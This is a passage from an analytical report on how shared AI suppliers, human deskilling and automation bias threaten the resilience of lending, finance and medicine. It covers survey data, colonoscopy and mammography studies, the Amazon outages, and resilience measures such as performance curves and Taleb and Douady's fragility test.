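| Three largest cloud suppliers' share of those reported | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model suppliers' share of those reported | 44% | 54% |
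| AI systems that come from outside suppliers | about 33% | 39% |

The increases may partly reflect changes in the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the responding firms and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The 2026 model figure also covers only suppliers whose models firms use through an online connection. Outside suppliers provided a higher share, 53 per cent, of the AI systems that matter most to the firms.

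Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76 per cent of the financial firms it surveyed used models from OpenAI, 57 per cent from Google, 35 per cent from Anthropic and 15 per cent from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These figures add up to 183 per cent, so the average firm used at least 1.8 of these four companies' models. The three largest cloud suppliers served more than 80 per cent of firms.

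A firm with two suppliers may be safer or less safe than a firm with one, depending on whether it needs both to operate. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If either can do the whole job, the firm stops 0.01 per cent of the time. If the firm uses one supplier to read loan applications and the other to check for fraud, and cannot lend without both, it stops about 2 per cent of the time. A survey that only counted suppliers would not distinguish between these cases.

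A regulator could not tell these cases apart without knowing whether firms can switch suppliers. British firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. This is stronger evidence of fragility than the market shares, because an untested plan may not work when a supplier fails.

### What the authorities only warn about

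Central banks' most serious claims concern events that have not happened. The Bank of England's July report sets out three scenarios for how advanced AI could affect cyber security. In the best case, firms use AI to fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, though they may come to depend on a handful of AI suppliers. In the middle scenario, large firms defend themselves well, but an attack or precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier affects many institutions at once. In the worst case, unfixed weaknesses accumulate and attackers use the same ones against several firms. The Bank calls these scenarios indicative and gives no probabilities.

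In all three scenarios, firms have to update their software much more often, and the Bank expects this to cause more errors and outages. The CrowdStrike file is a clear precedent, since it was a security update that reached customers quickly and without enough testing. The Bank is also preparing to use powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on.

Writing for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) warned in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that future crashes may come from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. He noted that some AI-based funds already adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones. This concern is plausible because the pace of the bond sales described by the Bank of England mattered as much as their size. However, Adrian gives no estimate of how similar the funds' models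 are. He also suggests that well-governed AI could reduce human biases and make decisions more varied.

The ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), ECB researchers concluded that shared suppliers could expose banks and asset managers to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks. A bank could also be exposed through its borrowers, if AI changes their businesses or they depend on the same suppliers. Most of the figures EconoTimes reports are about adoption, such as the 20 per cent of EU companies that used AI in 2025. They support the claim that exposure is growing but do not show how much a bank would lose if a supplier failed, and the researchers called for better data.

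AI traders may not all behave alike. In an earlier ECB publication, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated different kinds of algorithm with the same goals in the same environment and found fundamentally different results for financial stability. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that agents based on language models were less coordinated than the others but less predictable. Less coordination should reduce the risk of everyone selling together, but supervisors would find it harder to foresee what such agents will do.

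*The AI Resilience Challenge* (2026), a University of St. Gallen study, concluded that buying from several AI suppliers gives firms a false sense of security, because different systems often rely on similar data, designs and assumptions and so may fail for the same reasons. Zurich Insurance Group commissioned the study and took part in the research. The evidence came from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. Insurers have practical experience of claims that arrive together, but they also sell protection against risk, and interviews cannot establish how often AI systems fail together. Tests of commercial systems and language models support the same conclusion better, although their estimates of the overlap differ.

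Shared updates could cause joint failures in the same way. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February 2026 meeting of an advisory group chaired by officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Members were concerned that when suppliers change their AI systems at short notice, many firms could be affected together and have little control over the change. These are members' opinions rather than official findings, but the filter added to Fable 5 four months later was a change of this kind.

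### What carries over to learned decisions

Texas cytoplasm in corn and a credit score that treats mill wages as safe have the same kind of weakness. Both do well in ordinary tests because the condition that exposes the weakness is rare, and both spread because they save money. Using different kinds of corn or brands of credit score offers little protection if they all share the weakness.

The comparison with crop disease fits less well for how damage spreads. A fungus multiplies on the plants it attacks and then infects their neighbours, whereas a bad loan decision at one bank does not spread to another bank's model. Two lenders using the same score make the same mistake only if they receive similar applications, so the damage depends on how common the difficult cases become. Cheating the score spreads more like a fungus, because a trick that works on one lender will work on the others and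 people can pass it on.

Lenders can also harm one another through the results of their decisions, as the funds did in 2007. If all ten refuse credit to the town's shops, property prices may fall, which makes the lenders' remaining loans riskier because that property secures many of them. Corn farmers did not have this problem, because when one farmer's crop failed, the price of corn tended to rise, which helped those who still had some to sell. Hedden and Raghavan's warning against the crop analogy therefore applies less strongly to lending in a crisis than to hiring.

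Shared misjudgements are also harder to notice than blighted leaves or crashed computers. CrowdStrike knew within about an hour that something was wrong. Lenders learn of bad loans slowly and hardly ever learn of wrong rejections, so a flawed credit score that they share could do damage for much longer before anyone withdrew it.

Once someone has found the fault, a supplier can replace a model far faster than seed companies could replace corn, which needed a growing season. But a supplier that sends a hurried correction to every customer at once risks repeating CrowdStrike's mistake. Customers who had kept an older model running could switch back to it while the supplier tested the new one.

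An inspector in 1970 could have measured the country's exposure to Texas cytoplasm by counting the acres planted with it, because a plant either has it or doesn't. Exposure to a learned system is harder to measure, partly because lenders can use the same score differently. One may reject everyone below a certain score, while another uses the score only to decide which applications a person should read first. A shared supplier is also an unreliable sign of shared mistakes, since models from one company can disagree, as pymetrics' did, and competing suppliers' models can make the same mistakes. A regulator with a complete list of the banks' suppliers would know which banks would lose service if a supplier failed, but would still have to test the models on the same cases to find out which banks would misjudge the mill workers.

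## Human skill and spare staff as a fallback

When a hospital's scan-reading model fails or a lender's credit score goes wrong, the usual fallback is a person. People make good backups because they tend to fail on different cases from the model. A loan officer, for example, may have heard rumours about a local mill that the credit score doesn't take into account. European data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision seriously affects them.

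The human backup can weaken while the main system is working well, and the system's error rate on an ordinary day won't show it. Staff lose skills they no longer practise, reviewers start to accept whatever the system recommends, and managers cut staff who seem to have little to do.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. Automation also removes the routine work that taught operators how the plant behaves. When an operator has to take over, something is probably already wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice.

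An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time watching a computer run the plant may become a beginner again. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a poor last adjustment. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, which the next generation would not have.

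Monitoring the computer is also difficult. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The computer may also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to judge those decisions.

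Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She argued from examples and did not measure how fast skills fade. A loan officer, unlike a plant operator, usually has days to decide, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. But loans take so long to show results that an officer who has lost her judgement would probably need much longer than a plant operator to rebuild it.

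### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 performed without it in the three months after.

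The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

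Because the study compares two periods, something else that changed between them could explain the drop. The number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that this heavier workload might have lowered detection. But the count leaves out screening, and when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres gave the free appointments to other patients. Doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the count did. The extra patients came from waiting lists and may have differed from earlier ones, which could also have affected detection. Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

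Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less focused and motivated when the AI was off, which is more a problem of attention than of knowledge.

A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

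| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. The less experienced group seemed to keep some of the improvement, but this almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between individual doctors. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much.

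Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The drop may therefore be temporary. If so, patients would be at most risk in the first days of an outage, when doctors used to AI suddenly have to work without it. In a study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss, Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that unaided detection held up over three years of AI use. This counts against even a temporary drop, although doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period.

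### Following wrong advice

A reviewer who has kept her skills may still fail to use them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was correct | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
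|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any. The system was also wrong more often than a hospital would accept. If a system made fewer mistakes, radiologists might trust it more and scrutinise its suggestions less, including the wrong ones.

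Suppose a lender's model misjudges 10 per cent of applications and a loan officer working alone misjudges 20 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 2 per cent of applications. If the officer instead sees the model's recommendation first and accepts 80 per cent of its mistakes, both are wrong on 8 per cent. Her deference acts as a common cause of failure, even if she and the model would have made different mistakes working separately.

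People do not always defer to the computer. Bainbridge cites an earlier study in which people left most of the work to a computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Overriding can also introduce mistakes. Suppose a lender's model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40 of those but also overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions. The lender ends up with 60 + 45 = 105 mistakes, five more than without a reviewer.

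### Whether a second check is waste

A manager who sees a reviewer agree with the model day after day may decide that one of them is unnecessary. The political scientist Martin Landau argued against this reasoning in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Administrative reformers saw overlap between government agencies as waste and wanted a single agency for each job. Landau replied that a government without overlap is like a machine that stops when any one part breaks. He borrowed the engineers' formula for backups that fail independently. His example of overlap that protects people was the American constitution, with its two chambers of Congress, separate courts and state governments. He also thought overlap gives an organisation other ways to act when its usual one fails.

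In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, another political scientist, asked whether hiring more guards would make nuclear sites safer. He gave three reasons why it might not: guards may shirk because they expect others to be watching, managers who feel safer may take more risks, and every addition makes the system more complicated and creates new ways for it to fail. For example, an extra aircraft engine helps if another one stops, but it could also explode and destroy the others, just as an extra guard might help thieves.

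A loan reviewer who catches 60 per cent of a model's mistakes misses 40 per cent. Two equally careful, independent reviewers miss 16 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 35 per cent, together they miss 42 per cent. In this example, two reviewers are better than one only if each still catches at least 37 per cent.

False confidence can also cancel the benefit of a reviewer. If a reviewer catches half of all mistakes, a lender may feel able to buy a cheaper model that makes twice as many. As many mistakes then get through as before the lender hired the reviewer. Complexity does harm when the model and the reviewer each handle part of an application and neither the reviewer nor her manager knows who is responsible for a missing document.

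Sagan's examples show that a backup can make matters worse, but not how often it does, and they give no reason to prefer a system with no backup, so they do not refute Landau's argument. They do mean that a lender can't assume that employing reviewers protects anyone. A reviewer who agrees with the model 99 per cent of the time may be catching nearly all of its rare mistakes or none of them.

### Why spare staff look idle

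Even excellent reviewers can't replace a model if there are too few of them. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications a week, of which the model decides 950 and loan officers decide 50. If each officer can handle 25 a week, the lender needs two officers with the model and 40 without it. If it kept ten, eight would look idle in an ordinary week, but in an outage the ten could handle the most urgent quarter of the applications.

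Spare time also matters without an outage. If cases reach a single reviewer at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before she starts on a case as

ρ / (1 − ρ) × the average time per case

where ρ is the share of her time that she is busy. At 50 per cent, cases wait about as long as one case takes. At 90 per cent, they wait nine times as long. If 10 per cent more cases then arrive, she is busy 99 per cent of the time and the wait grows to 99 times the length of a case. A manager who removes the last of her spare time saves little on an ordinary day and leaves her unable to absorb even a small rise in work.

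*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar, more general argument that staying in control takes enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A lender with two officers and a broken model would have lost control in this way.

### The Amazon website failures of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe failures in a single week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and stopped shoppers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January, and had been pushing its engineers to use AI tools.

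*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the Financial Times and CNBC found in internal Amazon documents. According to the Financial Times, a document for a meeting about the failures originally named changes made with generative AI's help as a factor in a run of incidents over several months, but someone deleted this before the meeting. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the document as listing new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

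Amazon denied that its AI tools were at fault. It said the failures were unrelated, none involved code written by AI, and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. The company also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers using AI.

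Outsiders cannot check this account. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon stood by an earlier statement that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but provided no data for independent analysis. Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" also fits poorly with its own description, in which the engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. If that description is right, the engineer could have checked the advice but deferred to the tool.

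The evidence about job cuts is weaker. heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* cites the Financial Times for developers' reports that critical incidents had increased since the cuts, and notes that Amazon denies any connection. Nobody has shown that the people who left would have prevented the failures, and the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. The blog Last Week in AWS discusses earlier trouble in Amazon's cloud business, where the proposed remedy was for engineers to review each other's AI-generated changes. It points out that such reviews take the time of the kind of people Amazon had been laying off, which is true whatever caused the website failures.

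### When automation strengthens the fallback

Automation can also give people more time for the work that needs them. Bainbridge reports a study in which pilots planned further ahead in aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, probably because they did not also have to fly the plane. In difficult external conditions they planned less, probably because they left the problem to the autopilot. In another study, people did better with manual control when they had one simple thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. So automation seems to help most when people would otherwise have too much to do.

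AI may also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues found no such lasting benefit.

A model can add a lot of capacity in a crisis. Suppose the mill closes and the lender's applications double to 2,000 a week. Without a model, forty officers would fall 1,000 applications further behind every week. If a model could reliably decide 1,600, sixteen officers could handle the rest, and the other twenty-four could visit borrowers in trouble or make trial loans to market traders.

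This works only if the model is still reliable on those 1,600 applications. It probably is if the crisis mostly brings more of the usual work, such as routine requests to delay a payment, but probably not if most of the new applications come from laid-off mill workers, whom the model misjudges.

For this fallback to work, the lender must also have kept its forty officers. If it had kept only the two it needs in an ordinary week, they could handle 50 of the 400 applications that the model could not decide each week, and the backlog would grow by 350 a week. But managers often automate to employ fewer people. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in 2025 that the company would need fewer of them because of AI. The people who stay do not always get more time to think, either. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers in which time for uninterrupted work fell by 9 per cent among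 those who adopted AI tools.

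## Measuring the resilience of a learned decision system

A lender with forty loan officers and a lender with two can report the same error rate and similar profits in an ordinary year. Finding out which would cope better when a local mill closes requires measuring their performance over time. Engineers who study power grids and railways do this by plotting performance before, during and after a shock.

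### The resilience curve

Most engineers call the result a resilience curve, although *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the vertical axis shows performance. Kovalenko and Sornette describe a shock by the starting level, the depth of the fall, the recovery time and the final level. For a learned decision system, the time until somebody notices the fall matters too.

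Engineers often combine these into a total loss, which is the area between normal performance and the curve. If Q₀ is normal performance and Qₜ is performance in month t after the shock, the loss over T months is

(Q₀ − Q₁) + (Q₀ − Q₂) + … + (Q₀ − Q_T)

*Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces this approach to the "resilience triangle" that Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003. If performance drops instantly and then recovers at a constant rate, the area is a triangle, so a drop of 20 percentage points followed by a ten-month recovery gives a total loss of ½ × 20 × 10 = 100 point-months.

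Measured resilience depends on what counts as performance. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) measures the service that people receive instead of the condition of the equipment. A lender applying this approach to its decision system would count correct decisions rather than the hours the software was running.

Suppose two lenders each decide 1,000 applications a month for three years, and the mill closes at the end of the first year. Both hear about the closure. Lender A assumes its model will still work, and learns of the failure only when enough loans have gone bad. Lender B's loan officers recheck a sample of decisions every week.

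| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions before the closure | 95% | 92% |
| Correct decisions from the closure until the repair | 70% | 70% |
| Time until somebody notices the fall | 10 months | 2 months |
| Time from then until the repair | 2 months | 2 months |
| Correct decisions after the repair | 94% | 91% |
| Mistakes over the three years | 4,920 | 3,960 |

Lender A is more accurate in 24 of the 36 months, but it makes 960 more mistakes because it notices the problem eight months later. If such closures happened more than 68 months apart, A would make fewer mistakes overall, so early detection justifies only a limited loss of ordinary accuracy.

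Comparing each lender's accuracy with its own starting level can mislead. A lender that decided by tossing a coin would be right half the time before and after the closure, so it would appear to lose nothing. It is fairer to compare two systems by their total mistakes.

### Why a fall can go unnoticed

A credit model can return a score for every application within a second while many of its judgements are wrong, which makes its failure harder to notice than a power cut. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that hospitals without regular audits may keep using AI models whose performance has declined unnoticed. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends reviewing at least once a year whether each model needs a new check, and more often if a failure would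 put patients at greater risk. With yearly reviews, a fault that began at a random time would go undetected for six months on average, even if every review led to a check that found any fault present.

Checking a decision system more often does little for a lender that does not yet know which of its loans will default. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar delay with fraud, which a company may confirm only when a customer complains.

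Lenders also need enough outcomes to distinguish a real change from bad luck. Suppose a small lender makes 100 loans a month, and the closure raises the default rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The lender could raise an alarm when at least 10 loans in a batch of 100 default, or at least 29 in a batch of 400. Either rule would give a false alarm on about 3 per cent of batches in normal conditions. The smaller batch would reveal the change only about 55 per cent of the time and the larger one about 98 per cent, but the larger batch takes four months to fill. If it then takes six months to learn whether a loan will default, a lender using the larger batch finds out ten months after the closure, as lender A did.

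*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same trade-off with satellite images. Larger batches generally made changes easier to detect but took longer to collect and process. The benefit varied with the model and the detection method.

A lender can avoid waiting for outcomes by checking whether new applications look different from old ones. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three ways of doing this, including on chest X-rays from when COVID-19 first appeared. It found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in the data. Tracking the data is also a poor way to detect a drop in performance, because a change in the data may be harmless and a serious problem may not show up there at all. For example, if mill workers list the same wages as before but can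 no longer rely on them, their applications will look the same as last year's.

A lender can notice the fall before it has the data to repair its model. Two months after the closure, lender B has no finished loans from the new conditions to retrain on, so it has to repair its decisions some other way, perhaps by sending mill workers' applications to loan officers. Even when the small lender has 400 new outcomes, they will make up less than 4 per cent of a training set that also contains 10,000 old loans.

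The lender's response can also distort the measurement. Suppose 300 mill workers apply each month, 120 of whom would still repay, and the lender starts rejecting all 300. Its default rate on new loans may soon return to normal, but it is now wrongly rejecting 120 people a month. Because of the selective-labels problem, its records never show these mistakes, so a curve based on defaults would show a full recovery.

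Accuracy can stay low even after a model has adapted, because the new data may be harder to learn. After the closure, repayment may depend on who finds a new job, which nobody can predict well. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) proposed three measures to separate this problem from slow adaptation. If the best possible model would be right only 80 per cent of the time in the new conditions, 15 points of lender A's 25-point fall were unavoidable.

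### Woods's four senses of resilience

The curve mostly measures recovery, but people also use "resilience" to mean other things. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*, sorted these uses into four groups. Each would require different evidence from a lender with a credit model:

| Sense | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a shock | How long accuracy took to recover after past downturns |
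| Robustness | Continuing to work through a range of disturbances | A small fall in accuracy on loans from earlier recessions, or when payroll data are missing |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to cope with surprises beyond the planned range | How many urgent applications staff still decide well when managers switch off the model without warning |
| Sustained adaptability | Keeping the ability to adapt as conditions change | Useful changes to models and procedures after several different shocks over many years |

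Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which survive storms better than wooden ones but cost more and make recovery harder when they break. Similarly, a large credit model that combines dozens of data sources might cope well with a recession but take months to rebuild after a change it can't handle.

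Graceful extensibility is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody can list the surprises in advance. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, proposed measuring how close an organisation is to saturation, the point where current demands use up its capacity to respond. A lender with eight spare officers, who can each decide 25 applications a week, has room for 200 more. If the mill closes and another 150 applications need a person, it has room for 50. If the model then breaks down and 250 urgent applications arrive, 200 of them have to wait. If the model had broken down a month earlier, before the mill closed, only 50 would have had to wait.

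Woods also described three ways in which organisations fail to adapt, all of which could happen at a lender whose model had passed every accuracy test:

- It responds too slowly, for example by retraining its model every three months when borrowers' circumstances change every week.
- Its departments work against each other. Branch staff may offer laid-off workers a payment holiday while the model counts each missed payment against them.
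- It sticks to an outdated approach, for example by dismissing a rise in defaults as seasonal. Woods's own example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, before which NASA discounted signs of danger under pressure to keep to its schedule.

Most of Woods's evidence comes from case studies, such as hospital emergency departments coping with sudden crowds. These show that spare capacity matters, but don't provide a standard unit for measuring it. A count of available loan officers, for instance, would not show whether they still knew how to judge a loan.

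### The insurance effect

Many ecosystems remain productive because species that do the same job react differently to drought or cold. Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, modelled this "insurance hypothesis" mathematically. In their model, having more species made total productivity vary less over time (a buffering effect) and raised its average (a performance-enhancing effect).

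The same can happen with lenders. Suppose ordinary years and closure years are equally common, and each lender serves half the town. A lender that relies on wages makes 100 good loans in an ordinary year and 40 in a closure year. One that relies on savings makes 70 in either kind of year. Each would make twice as many if it served the whole town.

| Lenders in the town | Good loans, ordinary year | Good loans, closure year | Average |
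|---|---|---|---|
| Two that rely on wages | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| One of each, with half the town each | 170 | 110 | 140 |
| One of each, with borrowers moving to whichever does better | 200 | 140 | 170 |

Replacing one wage lender with a savings lender halves the swing between years without changing the average, which is the buffering effect. The average rises only if the better-suited lender has the spare staff and money to take over the other's customers. Yachi and Loreau likewise found that the benefits depend on how individual responses combine into the total and how much they differ in timing. The buffering effect makes a fall shallower but does not determine how quickly anyone notices or repairs it.

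*Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* found both effects in an experiment with marine bacteria. But *The illusion of functional stability* found that redundancy, or having many species that can do the same job, did not guarantee insurance. It measured microbes' shared abilities separately from how differently their gene activity changed with conditions. Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003) had already argued in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* that differences in response among species with the same function are critical to resilience.

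A lender could measure response diversity by running all its models on the same altered or historical records and comparing how much each one's accuracy changes. Suppose a mill closure reduces the accuracy of two wage models by 25 and 22 percentage points, but that of a savings model by only 5. A fall in house prices reduces the wage models' accuracy by 3 or 4 points and the savings model's by 12. Either wage model is then better paired with the savings model than with the other wage model, even if the two wage models make different mistakes in an ordinary year.

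Tieman and Markou cite response diversity as a motivation for their test of language models, but they compared the models on fixed benchmarks without changing the conditions. They also suggest comparing whole configurations, including a model's instructions, memory and tools, because two companies can set up the same model very differently. Walker, Crepin and colleagues argue that people must now design and manage response diversity in fields such as public health and transport, instead of taking it for granted.

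### Taleb and Douady's fragility test

A coffee cup can survive thousands of small knocks but not one hard one. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, used this feature, harm that grows faster than the stress, to detect fragility without estimating how likely each stress is. If L(x) is the loss under normal conditions x, and Δ is a change in those conditions, the test compares the average loss on either side of normal with the loss at normal:

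H = ½ × [L(x + Δ) + L(x − Δ)] / L(x)

An H of 1 means the harm from worse conditions exactly offsets the benefit of better ones. If H is above 1, variation increases the average loss.

Their example is a government that expects 9 per cent unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 per cent unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 per cent it would be 550 billion. The average of those two deficits is 312.5 billion, so H is about 1.56. If 8 and 10 per cent were equally likely, a budget based only on the expected unemployment rate would underestimate the average deficit by 112.5 billion.

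Taleb and Douady suggest a similar test for an "overoptimized" airport, which is to raise and lower traffic by 10 per cent and compare the average travel time with the normal one. The same test works for the loan reviewer whose queue lengthens as she gets busier. The waits below are multiples of the average time she spends on a case:

| Share of her time in use | Normal wait | 10% fewer cases | 10% more cases | H |
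|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.3 | 99 | 5.7 |

The effects of quiet and busy periods nearly cancel out at 50 per cent, but at 90 per cent a rise in cases does far more harm than an equal fall does good. A manager could find this out without knowing how likely either change was.

Taleb and Douady say their test outperforms bank stress tests, and mention that Dexia got into trouble days after passing one. They would ask a bank that reports its losses for a 15 per cent fall in the stock market to recalculate them for falls of 10 and 20 per cent. The extra calculations are useful and take little work, but the Dexia case alone does not show that the test works better in general.

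The test also depends on accurate loss figures. If a lender's model treats mill wages as safe, it will underestimate losses from higher unemployment, and H may come out close to 1. Taleb and Douady acknowledge that the test cannot detect an error caused by leaving out an important variable. The result also depends on the size of the change tested. Suppose a lender loses nothing at zero unemployment, 2 million at 4 per cent, 3 million at 6 per cent and 4 million at 8 per cent, but 30 million at 12 per cent because the town's shops start to close. Starting from 6 per cent, a test with changes of 2 points gives an H of 1, while one with changes of 6 points gives an H of 5.

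### Measured declines and recoveries

The most detailed measurements of how models decline and recover come from hospitals. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Their data covered 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. For the main test, they trained the model on data up to 2018 and ran it on data from the following period as if it were in use.

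To avoid waiting for deaths, they looked for changes in the pattern of the model's predictions over a moving 14-day window. They found no change for the pandemic as a whole, but the shorter windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Ordinary changes in hospital practice also reduced the model's accuracy. At one hospital, staff changed how often they ordered two common blood tests. Subasri and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After these changes, accuracy fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and after the change in one of the tests it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. An upgrade to a third test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift. A hospital that tracked only the model's overall accuracy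 could therefore miss a serious decline for some patients, and it would be hard to guess which changes matter.

Updating the model whenever the monitoring system detected a shift significantly improved its predictions during the pandemic. This is good evidence that early detection can speed up recovery, but the study only simulated deployment on old records. No doctor acted on the predictions, so the study does not show how many patients worse predictions would have harmed. In a live hospital, doctors might also prevent some of the predicted deaths, which would make correct warnings look like errors when the hospital retrained the model.

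*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used a similar design for models that predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two hospitals. It also tracked how often the models raised alerts and how often they over- or underdiagnosed patients. These measures are closer to what a hospital needs to know, because a model can rank patients as accurately as before while sending staff twice as many alerts.

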